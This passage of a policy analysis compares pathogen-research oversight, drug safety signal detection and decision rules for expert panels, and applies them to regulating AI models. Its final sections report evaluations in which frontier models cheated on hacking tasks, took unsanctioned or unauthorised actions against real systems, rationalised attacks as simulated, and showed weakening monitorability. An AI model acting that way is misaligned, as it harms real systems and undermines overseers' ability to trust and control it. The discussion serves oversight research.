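Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reports that a university biosafety committee and Boston's public health board had both approved the work. But NIAID, whose grants the researchers had acknowledged, learned of the experiment from media coverage. Emily Erbelding, who directed the institute's division of microbiology and infectious diseases, said her staff would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance. According to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*, they could then have referred the work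 to the department if it met the framework's definition. Erbelding also said that neither the original application nor the progress reports had made the work clear.

The university denied breaking any rule. In CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*, it disputed that the work was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a microbe new or stronger traits. It argued that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus.

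The dispute then moved to who had paid for the experiment. Waters (2022), the university's head of research, wrote to NIH that the researchers should not have cited three of the five NIH grants named in their paper, because the work did not arise from those grants or fall within their scope. The other two had paid for instruments. If she was right, the researchers may have had no duty to consult NIAID, even though the source of funding had no effect on how dangerous the virus was.

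Some researchers told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that federal guidance was vague about what scientists had to disclose after receiving a grant. When *Nature* published the study in January 2023, *Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly* (Achenbach, 2023) still described confusion over the study's funding and whether the research had needed more government oversight.

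The experiment did not reach departmental review because the local committees that knew about it were not responsible for making the federal referral, and the institute that could make the referral did not know about it. This doesn't prove that the experiment was too dangerous, and the review might well have approved it. Funders also have trouble noticing when a project changes, because they rely on the original application and periodic reports. AI developers change their models much more often, so a panel that reviews a model only once would be even more likely to miss changes.

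### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The policy kept a list of agents for one category of research and used expected outcomes for the other. Scientists were to make the first assessment. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

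That same month, President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH suspended such projects in June. Under the order, new restrictions were due within a few months, but Reason (2025) found in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). The government describes it as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, although the 2017 framework already worked without a list. The bigger changes are that the new policy covers any biological agent, not just those likely to cause a pandemic, and bans federal funding outright for the most dangerous work.

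The ban applies to research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it can infect and recreating an extinct agent. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome needs review by a new independent board, which checks that the ban does not apply and then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, ideally within 90 days.

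Several of the new rules address the failure to refer projects. Every scientist seeking federal money for life sciences research must state in writing whether the proposed work falls into either category. The institution must certify the statement, and the agency must look for dangerous projects that both missed. The new board may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative statements each year, so it does not have to rely entirely on referrals.

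Suppose scientists submit 8,000 negative statements in a year and 20 of them are wrong. If the board audited 2,000 at random and recognised every error among them, it would find about 5. It could then estimate a total of about 20, though only roughly with so few cases. The audit would miss most of the errors, but under the 2017 framework nobody could know even roughly how many there were. A regulator could do something similar for AI by testing a random sample of models that neither a threshold nor an expert had flagged.

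An audit of proposals might not have caught the Boston experiment, because the original application reportedly did not describe it clearly. The policy relies on scientists to report work that changes later. Anyone who realises that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

The new board should also reduce the conflict between funding and reviewing research. According to ASPR, an outside research centre that works for the government will administer the board to protect its independence. Funding agencies will still decide which potentially dangerous projects to support, but they will no longer control everything the reviewers see.

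Counting from the policy's date, agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the board and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage gives them 180 days for the guidance, or until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged projects on hold until the board and the guidance are in place. ASPR's page lists no reviews under the new policy and says details of the board will come "at a later date".

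The policy leaves a gap for AI because it does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make or modify an agent based on such a design. A program that only designs proteins probably also falls outside the EU panel's alerts, so neither system gives experts a clear way to refer the program itself.

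### Oversight that does not depend on funding

The Boston dispute would have been simpler if the duty to seek review had depended on the experiment instead of the grant. The Select Agent Program already works this way for the agents on its list, since private laboratories must register just as universities do. For other agents, HHS may not know that a privately funded laboratory exists. When GAO asked White House officials how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded, they could not say.

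Canada has a broader licensing system. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires laboratories to hold a licence for most work with human pathogens above the lowest risk group, whoever pays for it. The Act lists many pathogens and also covers unlisted ones that pose a comparable risk. The authorities therefore know which laboratories, including private ones, handle dangerous microbes. But a licence does not guarantee that an expert will examine each new experiment, so people inside the laboratory still need to recognise when a project has become more dangerous.

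The 2026 US policy moves partway towards this model. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research must now look for dangerous projects funded from other sources and report them every year to their main federal funder. The policy only encourages equivalent checks at institutions that receive no such money. It acknowledges that stopping such research nationwide would require new legislation.

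For AI, oversight based on public funding would miss the leading developers, which pay for their own research. The EU ties most of its duties on developers to placing a model on the market, which leaves a similar gap for models still in testing. The closest equivalent to Canada's approach would be a licence for developing or testing highly capable models, whether or not the company planned to release them.

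### The complaint about vague categories

Many scientists object that broad outcome categories delay useful work. The Chinese magazine article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the US government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous.

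Huxiu also quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported tighter rules, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes experts who warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

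The harm from delaying research depends on how useful the research is, which experts also dispute. GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 report. Seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but the literature GAO reviewed contains the same disagreement.

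Supporters of outcome categories can reply that some vagueness is unavoidable. If lawmakers could describe every dangerous experiment precisely, they could list them all and would not need a board. The 2026 policy also gives more guidance than the 2017 framework did. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect one with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes possible but highly unlikely results. Urgent projects can get a review within 30 days.

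This reply is a convincing defence of broad categories, but it doesn't justify the long pause. NIH suspended projects 13 months before the government published the policy that was supposed to sort them. During that time, scientists who thought their work was harmless had no new board to persuade. A government that wants experts to use broad judgement should have reviewers ready before it stops the work, or at least prioritise projects that look safe.

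Penalties also affect how people interpret a vague rule. Under the 2017 framework, an agency could avoid a delay by reading "reasonably anticipated" narrowly, at little risk to itself, which encouraged misses. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This encourages false alarms, because the safest response to any doubt is to refer the project or abandon it. An AI law that punished researchers for failing to recognise a dangerous model would probably also encourage false alarms, and could send a small panel more weak warnings than it could handle.

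Reviewers can make a broad category clearer without narrowing it by publishing examples of what they accepted and rejected, with sensitive details removed. The new board must report on its recommendations every year, so scientists may gradually learn how it decides. They learned very little from the HHS group's four cases in seven years, two of which had no published proposal for the rejected work.

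## How do drug regulators turn a few reports into a safety signal?

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, search them for unusual patterns and ask experts which patterns deserve investigation. They do much of the searching with statistics, but an expert can also pick out a case that the statistical search missed. Two well-documented reports of a rare and serious illness can be enough to start a review.

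### Spontaneous reports

Most reports are "spontaneous", meaning that a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspected, without needing proof, that a medicine had caused harm and reported it outside any planned study. In the EU these reports go into EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received about 1.77 million reports on authorised medicines in 2025, three-quarters of them spontaneous. The 1.77 million reports concerned about 1.13 million cases, because follow-up reports on the same patient count separately.

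The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). According to FDA's procedures for biological products, a 2007 law directed the agency to screen these reports and publish potential signals of serious risk every quarter.

### The European route from report to recommendation

The first step in EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) is detection, in which reviewers read individual reports, run statistics on the whole database, or do both. The guideline recommends checking the data on each medicine at least every six months, and more often for medicines under additional monitoring.

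Whoever finds a possible signal must then validate it by checking that the evidence justifies further analysis. Reviewers consider whether the timing fits, whether the patients had other likely causes of illness, and whether higher doses brought stronger reactions. A "positive rechallenge", in which a patient recovers after stopping the medicine and falls ill again after restarting it, is especially persuasive. Reviewers also check whether the medicine's label already mentions the reaction.

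Within 30 days, someone must decide whether to confirm the signal and send it to EMA's expert committee on drug safety, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). Confirmation does not mean the medicine caused the harm. For a medicine with EU-wide authorisation, the committee's rapporteur for that medicine decides. For other medicines, a lead member state usually decides. If a signal involves several rapporteurs, any one of them can send it to the committee. Anyone who declines to confirm a signal should give reasons, which EMA shares with the companies. By contrast, the EU's AI panel needs 31 votes to send an alert, and the AI Office has no duty to give reasons for closing one.

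The PRAC decides how urgent the signal is by considering how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the medicine and what other treatments they have. If the committee needs more data, the company usually has two months to supply them and the committee has 60 days to assess them, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). The company has a legal duty to cooperate. The committee then publishes a recommendation, which may be to continue routine monitoring, change the label, run a new study, inspect the company or begin a formal EU-wide review (standard or urgent). Regulators can take protective measures before the assessment ends.

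In 2025, for example, the committee examined reports of older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease. EMA reports that EudraVigilance data played a central role, and that the European Commission then started a formal review.

A signal that needs one round of extra data takes roughly six months from validation to recommendation. Emergencies have a faster route. A company that identifies an "emerging safety issue", such as an unexpected rise in deaths during a trial, must notify regulators within three working days. EMA asks companies not to overload this route with less urgent information.

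### The American procedure

FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) lets staff in any part of the agency's drug centre open a signal. They can base it on side-effect reports, clinical trials, published research, inspections or a patient's blog. One employee can decide whether the signal needs a full evaluation, but a team from the relevant disciplines must carry it out. The team includes the person who identified the signal or that person's supervisor.

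The two systems set these time limits:

| Stage | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to look further | 30 days after validation | About 45 days after identification |
| Full evaluation | Usually 2 months for company data, then 60 days for assessment | 6 months for an important potential risk, 12 months for other potential risks |
| Extra time | Further rounds if needed | Up to 6 months |
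| Emergency | Company notifies regulators within 3 working days | Drug centre's leaders set the timetable |

US drug regulators could therefore take more than 19 months to reach a decision on an ordinary potential risk, which would be far too slow for most AI models.

At the end of its evaluation, FDA classifies the risk as identified, refuted or indeterminate. If the risk is indeterminate, the agency decides whether to keep actively monitoring it. If it does, it names a responsible employee and estimates when new data will arrive. The AI Office's procedure for alerts has no indeterminate category, although many early warnings about AI will probably be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

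### The proportional reporting ratio

With more than a million new reports a year, reviewers need help deciding where to look. A common tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which measures whether a particular illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 (a) | 388 (b) | 400 |
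| All other drugs | 500 (c) | 99,500 (d) | 100,000 |

The formula divides the illness's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (12/400) / (500/100,000) = 0.03/0.005 = 6

Liver failure is therefore six times as common among reports about this drug as among reports about the others.

A widely used screening rule flags a combination of drug and illness if the PRR is at least 2, a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4, and there are at least three cases. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the illness were unrelated. A value of 4 is a little above the conventional threshold for statistical significance. In this example, chance would produce about 2 cases of liver failure, but there were 12. Chi-squared is about 49, and the combination easily passes all three tests.

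This rule is a fixed threshold like the one for training compute, but its consequences are much milder because crossing it only leads a reviewer to look more closely. Regulators can therefore set it low and accept many false alarms.

### Two cases that fail the count

Now suppose two of the drug's 400 reports are of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, compared with 10 of the 100,000 reports for other drugs. The PRR is 50 and chi-squared is far above 4, but the combination fails the rule because there are only two cases.

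In the EU, reviewers would still look at it. EMA keeps a list of about 60 "designated medical events", conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. EMA's *Signal management* calls the list a "safety net" that directs attention to such reports regardless of the statistics. If both patients were healthy before taking the drug and had no other likely cause of the illness, the reviewers could validate the signal.

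The list is itself a fixed threshold, since someone decided in advance which conditions belong on it, but reviewers can look beyond it. EMA tells them to use scientific judgement in choosing drug-event combinations, and accepts that some may need investigation even if they fail the statistical tests. FDA's 2005 *Guidance for Industry* went further and accepted that even one well-documented case could be a signal, particularly if the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again or if the illness is extremely rare without the drug.

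That guidance still defined a signal as a concern about more harmful events than expected. By 2020 FDA had dropped the requirement that events exceed the expected number. The newer definition suits AI better, because nobody has a baseline for how often a new model will help someone attack a hospital.

The safety net may have less effect than its designers hoped. Among signals published between 1986 and 2020, those about designated medical events had a median of 15 supporting reports, compared with 20 for other events. The median delay between the first report and publication was about the same for both groups. If reviewers consistently acted on one or two striking cases, the designated events should have had a much lower median number of reports and a much shorter median delay. However, the reports may have accumulated in the global database before anyone studied them, so the authorities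 did not necessarily wait for 15 cases before acting.

### How well statistical screening works

Evans, Waller and Davis proposed the three-part rule in 2001 and tested it on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs. It flagged 481 drug-reaction combinations. About 70% were side effects that doctors already recognised, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17% needed further evaluation. So the rule found many real side effects, but reviewers had to sort out which flags were new. The test examined only flagged combinations, so it did not measure how many known harms the rule missed.

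Of 4,520 signals published from 1986 to 2020, about half rested on clinical review of individual reports and about a third on statistical analysis. Only 54% had become statistically unusual in the World Health Organization's global database by the year they were published, though that database uses a different measure from the PRR. About 13% had no reports there before that year. These figures exclude harms that nobody noticed, but they suggest that a regulator relying on statistics alone would have missed or delayed many warnings.

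Good documentation seems to matter more than the type of illness. Signals with very complete reports were published a median of two or three years after the first report, while the others took about eight to ten. Obvious reactions are easier to document, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a few detailed reports may help a regulator more than a long list of vague ones.

EMA reports that its staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025, all for substances in medicines with EU-wide authorisation. The PRAC considered 60 confirmed signals that year, of which EMA had validated 33 and member states 27. If EMA's 33 all came from that year's potential signals, about one in 36 reached the committee. About 85% of the 60 confirmed signals included data from the EudraVigilance database, though people may have first noticed some of the problems elsewhere.

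Of the 60 signals, 26 led to a recommendation to update the medicine's label, 12 needed only routine monitoring and one led to a formal review. The other 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. The committee can have this fairly high success rate because paid staff discard most leads before the experts meet. The EU's AI panel has no comparable group to screen leads for its members, who prepare alerts unpaid.

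The FDA's record is harder to interpret. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues studied signals that the agency had published from FAERS. HealthDay News (2022) reports that they found 603 signals from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had resolved 68.5% of these by December 2021, and 78% of the resolved signals had led to regulatory action, mostly label changes.

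A regulatory action does not prove that the drug caused the harm, so the rate of false alarms may not be as low as it looks. The researchers looked for independent support for the agency's actions and found it in published studies for only about a third of them, according to RAPS. They found none in public assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying large sets of health records. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency had good evidence that it did not publish or acted on weak evidence.

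Giving more people the same data may not produce many more signals. From February 2018, the EU ran a pilot in which companies had to search EudraVigilance for signals about selected drugs and notify regulators. They sent 61 separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. These figures understate what the companies contributed, because they could report other signals through label changes or periodic safety reports. But the EU ended the pilot in 2025. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), companies must still monitor the database but no longer send these separate notifications. If AI experts see only the same published tests as the AI Office, they may also find little that officials have missed.

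### Rofecoxib and David Graham

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case in which a regulator saw a signal and acted late. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. By March 2000 Merck had results from VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Twenty patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

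The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA's outside advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the new label did not appear until April 2002, two years after the trial results. At the time, the agency had to negotiate label changes with the company.

Stronger evidence came from APPROVe, a trial that did have a placebo group. It tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

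David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, had meanwhile led a study of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare company. His team compared patients who had serious heart disease with similar patients who did not. Patients taking high doses of rofecoxib had about 3.6 times the risk of those taking celecoxib, a competing drug. Before the withdrawal, Graham concluded that doctors should not prescribe high doses of rofecoxib.

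In November 2004 Graham told a Senate committee that his managers had pressed him to change this conclusion. He said one senior official had argued for the change because the agency was not considering a warning against high doses. Graham also complained that the same office that had approved the drug decided whether to act against it. FDA officials defended the agency's conduct at the same hearing.

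His managers had a scientific reason to be cautious, because the study was observational and its result for high doses was compatible with anything from 1.3 to 10 times the risk. That justified stating the uncertainty clearly, but it did not justify making a scientist's conclusion match the agency's plans. Results from VIGOR, a randomised trial, had already raised the same concern.

The FDA has since gained the power to order a label change, and a company has 30 calendar days to submit the change or a rebuttal, according to FDA (2019). The 2020 signal procedure requires a specialist from the surveillance office to join any team that reviews side-effect reports or population studies, and it provides ways to take a disagreement to senior managers. If the agency had treated the VIGOR result as an important potential risk under this procedure, it would have had to reach a decision by about May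 2001, even with the maximum extension.

The procedure doesn't fully resolve Graham's complaint. Surveillance specialists can give their views, but for most new drugs, a senior member of the Office of New Drugs still makes the final decision on a signal, and this office also handles approvals. A similar problem arose in US pathogen research, where the institute that funded most of the work also decided which projects to refer for review.

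### What reports cannot show

Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to detecting rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. In the APPROVe trial, patients on the drug had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.8 on placebo. A doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib could not have noticed this difference, and would have had little reason to blame a painkiller for an older patient's heart attack. Reports work much better when a drug causes an illness that is otherwise rare.

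They also don't show how common a harm is, because reports alone don't show how many people took the drug. The 12 reports of liver failure in the earlier example made up 3% of the drug's reports, but this does not mean that 3% of patients had liver failure. Twelve cases would be about 1 in 800 if 10,000 people took the drug, but about 1 in 800,000 if 10 million did.

Many cases also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. At that rate, 12 reports would represent about 200 cases. This need not distort the PRR if people under-report all the drug's side effects to the same extent, because the missing reports cancel out. The PRR becomes misleading when people are more willing to report some harms than others.

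Publicity can have this effect. If a news story about liver failure prompted doctors to report 12 old cases they had ignored, the PRR in the example would rise from 6 to almost 12, although the drug was no more dangerous. Publicity about a different symptom could hide the signal. If 800 people reported mild headaches after a television programme, liver failure would fall to 1% of the drug's reports and the PRR to 2. A few more headache reports would push the PRR below the threshold.

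One partial remedy is to repeat the analysis in another database. For example, in *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) searched two decades of FAERS reports about an acne drug using the PRR and three other measures, then checked the results in EudraVigilance. An editorial, *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, recommends such comparisons because the statistics reflect how people report as much as what the drug does. The comparisons help less when the same news story influences what people report to both databases.

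### What an AI incident database would lack

An AI incident database would share these problems and lack some of the features that make drug reports usable. Public collections, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news coverage. Journalists write about unusual harms and famous companies, so these collections contain few of the routine reports that a PRR uses for comparison. A chatbot might have a high share of fraud reports only because a newspaper had investigated it.

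Drug databases also use standard names for medicines and illnesses. A report about an AI system may mention only "a chatbot", without identifying the model, its version, its instructions or the tools it could use. Even a product name might not identify the model, because one product can use different models and the same model can appear in other products under different names. Case counts would mean little unless someone recorded these details first.

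Developers have better information about usage than drug companies usually do. OpenAI could estimate the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of a mental health crisis because it had records of their conversations. If developers shared such figures, a regulator could calculate rates instead of relying on reporting ratios. Investigators could also rerun a logged conversation on the same version of a model, which is safer than giving a patient a suspect drug again. Both would require the developer's records, though investigators could rerun a conversation without them if the user had kept a copy and the model was publicly available.

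Even a good database would probably miss many of the models that most need an expert's attention. Suppose two of its four reports about a small open-weight model involved malware, as did 50 of its 1,000 reports about other models. The PRR would be 0.5/0.05 = 10, but the model would fail the rule because it had only two cases. A specialist should still examine those two reports, especially if they describe attacks that other small models could not carry out. The database would also have no reports of harm from a model that nobody had yet used to cause any.

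## How strong must the evidence for a flag be?

The evidence for a flag should be stronger when the response to it would be more burdensome. A small chance of serious danger can justify asking a developer for documents, but taking a model off the market requires a much higher probability. Decision theory offers a simple way to work out how much higher.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let L be the loss that a response would avert if the model is dangerous, and C the cost of the same response if it is safe. The expected benefit of responding is p × L and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so a regulator should respond when:

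pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides and dividing by C + L gives the minimum probability:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a response would avert a loss of 1,000 units. An inquiry that costs 1 unit is worth opening if p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A withdrawal that costs 200 units is worth making if p is above 200/1,200, or about 16.7%. Only the ratio of C to L matters, so the units can be anything.

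By this rule, a regulator can be right to withdraw a model that is probably safe. "More likely than not" is the correct standard only when the two mistakes are equally harmful. *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation* (Page, 1983) makes this point about lawsuits over chemical hazards. Its example is a drug that gives pregnant women relief from nausea worth $300 million but would do $1 billion of harm if it caused birth defects. Wrongly banning the drug would cost $300 million, and wrongly leaving it on sale would cost $700 million, which is the harm minus the relief. The drug should therefore be banned if the probability that it causes birth defects is at least 300/(300 + 700), or 30%, so a court that put the probability at 45% should find against the manufacturer.

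Page also showed that a court following this rule would have many more false alarms than misses. In his example of 1,000 similar cases, the chance of harm, based on the evidence, is 10% in 300 cases, 40% in 500 and 80% in 200. The court acts in the last two groups and should expect 340 false alarms and 30 misses. Those 370 errors would cost $123 billion. If the court acted only when the probability was above 50%, it would make 270 errors, but 230 of them would be missed harmful drugs, and the total cost would rise to $173 billion.

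Doctors use the same formula. They may treat a patient for malaria when the disease is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. But people often can't put a number on the losses. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest starting from the probability, p, and working out what ratio of losses would justify acting, which is (1 − p)/p. A panel that saw a 2% chance of danger could then ask whether missing the danger would be at least 49 times as bad as opening a needless inquiry, without having to put a number on the harm from a catastrophe.

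Using the same L for an inquiry and a withdrawal is a simplification. An inquiry averts nothing unless it finds the danger and leads to effective measures. If that happened half the time, L would be 500 and the minimum probability for an inquiry would double to 0.2%. A withdrawal can also avert less than the full loss, for example if many people have already downloaded the model. If it averted only 300 units, the minimum probability for a withdrawal would rise from 16.7% to 40%.

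### What a flag does to the probability

Experts who are usually right about individual models can still be wrong about most of the models they flag. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and that experts flag 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Among 10,000 models, they would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous models and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models, or about 14%, would be dangerous. Given the costs above, a flag would justify an inquiry but not a withdrawal.

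The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the flag, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. Experts are 16 times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one (80% divided by 5%), so the flag multiplies the odds by 16, the likelihood ratio, giving 16 to 99. Another laboratory might then get a bad result on a test that dangerous models fail five times as often as safe ones. If the laboratory's errors were independent of the experts', the odds would rise to 80 to 99, a probability of about 45%, which would be enough for a withdrawal.

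People tend to do this kind of reasoning badly. Nixon and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which 553 medical practitioners estimated the probability of disease in four clinical scenarios. The practitioners widely overestimated it, both before and after they saw test results. AI experts may make the same mistake, especially as nobody knows what share of models is dangerous. A panel should therefore state its starting estimate separately from the strength of its new evidence, so that others can substitute their own starting estimate.

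If 1% of models are dangerous and a probability of only 0.1% justifies an inquiry, the regulator should open an inquiry into every model, flagged or not. In practice it has too few staff, so C must also include the loss from not using the same staff to examine a more suspicious model. If this raised C from 1 to 20, the standard would rise to about 2%. Flagged models, at 14%, would meet it, but unflagged ones, at about 0.2%, would not. So when staff are scarce, flags are useful mainly for deciding which models to examine first.

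### Voting rules

A panel's voting rule also sets a standard of evidence. Consider 60 members who judge independently. A dangerous model convinces each of them with probability 0.45 and a safe one with probability 0.20. The binomial distribution gives the chance that enough members are convinced:

| Votes needed | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (a quarter) | over 99.9% | 21% |
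| 20 (a third) | 97.5% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 74% | 0.01% |
| 31 (a majority) | 18% | almost none |

A majority rule, which the EU panel uses for its alerts, would miss more than four in five dangerous models. A one-third rule would catch nearly all of them and flag about one safe model in 100. Adding members would not help a majority rule catch more dangerous models, because each member is more likely than not to miss the danger. Under that rule, a panel of 20 with the same abilities would catch 25% of dangerous models, compared with 18% for the panel of 60.

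If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, more than 99.9% of the models flagged by a majority of these members would be dangerous. An inquiry requires far less certainty than that. Under the one-third rule, about 48% of flagged models would be dangerous, which would justify even a withdrawal at the costs assumed above.

These results depend heavily on independence, which real panels don't have. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of many expert panels respond to one shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding members only makes the panel more likely to reach the wrong conclusion.

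Suppose instead that the evidence about half of the dangerous models is clear and convinces each member with probability 0.70, while the evidence about the other half is thin and does so with probability 0.20. The average is still 0.45, but both voting rules now catch only about half of the dangerous models. Suppose also that misleading evidence about one safe model in ten convinces each member with probability 0.65, and that the evidence about the other safe models does so with probability 0.15. The average is still 0.20, but both rules now flag about 10% of safe models. Changing the voting rule would achieve almost nothing here, so the panel would do better to get a second, separate source of evidence.

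Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that, under more realistic assumptions, large panels are fallible but still better than small ones. Members can make their judgements more independent by writing down their estimates before they discuss the case, or by dividing into groups that run different tests.

Votes don't record how confident each member is. Suppose six cyber specialists put the chance of danger at 20% and the other 54 members put it at 0.05%. If the standard for an inquiry is 0.1%, nine in ten members would vote against one, although the average estimate is about 2%. Page found the same problem in courts. When a possible harm is severe compared with the benefits, a court will tend to be too lax if it asks whether the probability of harm more likely than not exceeds the standard. It should use the average of the probabilities it considers plausible.

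Averaging 60 members' probability estimates could let one member trigger an inquiry alone, because a single claim of certainty would raise the average to at least 1.7%. Requiring the support of one-third of members is a reasonable compromise if they vote on whether the model deserves an inquiry, not on whether they believe it is dangerous. The EU panel already uses that fraction to authorise requests for information.

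### What counts as evidence

A test that other people can repeat is usually the best evidence about a model. The report should specify the model's version, instructions and tools, and the number of attempts. AISI, for example, ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking tasks and counted how often they broke the rules to reach the goal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. With 475 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 percentage points, so the test can't show which of the two OpenAI models broke the rules more often.

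AISI also cautions that its automated monitor may have missed some cheating, so the true rates could be higher. Asking the models would not have revealed the true rates either, because when AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

Real incidents can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test, but they often leave its cause and frequency unclear. In AISI's cyber test of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in 9 of 43 runs (21%). A flag about that model should use the 21% rate, because the combined 8% makes the model look safer.

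A developer might respond that a model in such an incident thought its victims were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this defence by recreating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their study also turned an incident that would otherwise have been hard to interpret into a repeatable test.

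Logs can provide evidence about events that nobody noticed at the time. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for cases where a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. As the first search shows, a developer's statement that it checked its logs is weak reassurance unless it also reports which logs it checked and how.

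Expert forecasts can draw attention to a danger before any test or incident does. In May 2026 AISI published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how AI systems might become harder to oversee. It then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, as the report had forecast, and some faster than the institute had expected. But a forecast about AI systems in general can't show that one model is more dangerous than another. It could support a decision to test for a new danger, but rarely a flag on its own.

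Insider testimony is harder to grade. Employees may know of tests that the company never published, or see warning signs early, as an OpenAI team did before the Hugging Face breach. But an insider may have seen only part of the evidence, or be in a dispute with the company. Testimony is much more useful if the insider names a test, a date and the place where the company keeps the record. An authority can then check the account with one request for documents, so even without corroboration it may meet the standard for an inquiry, though it should not be enough for a withdrawal.

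### Why a clean test can't clear a model

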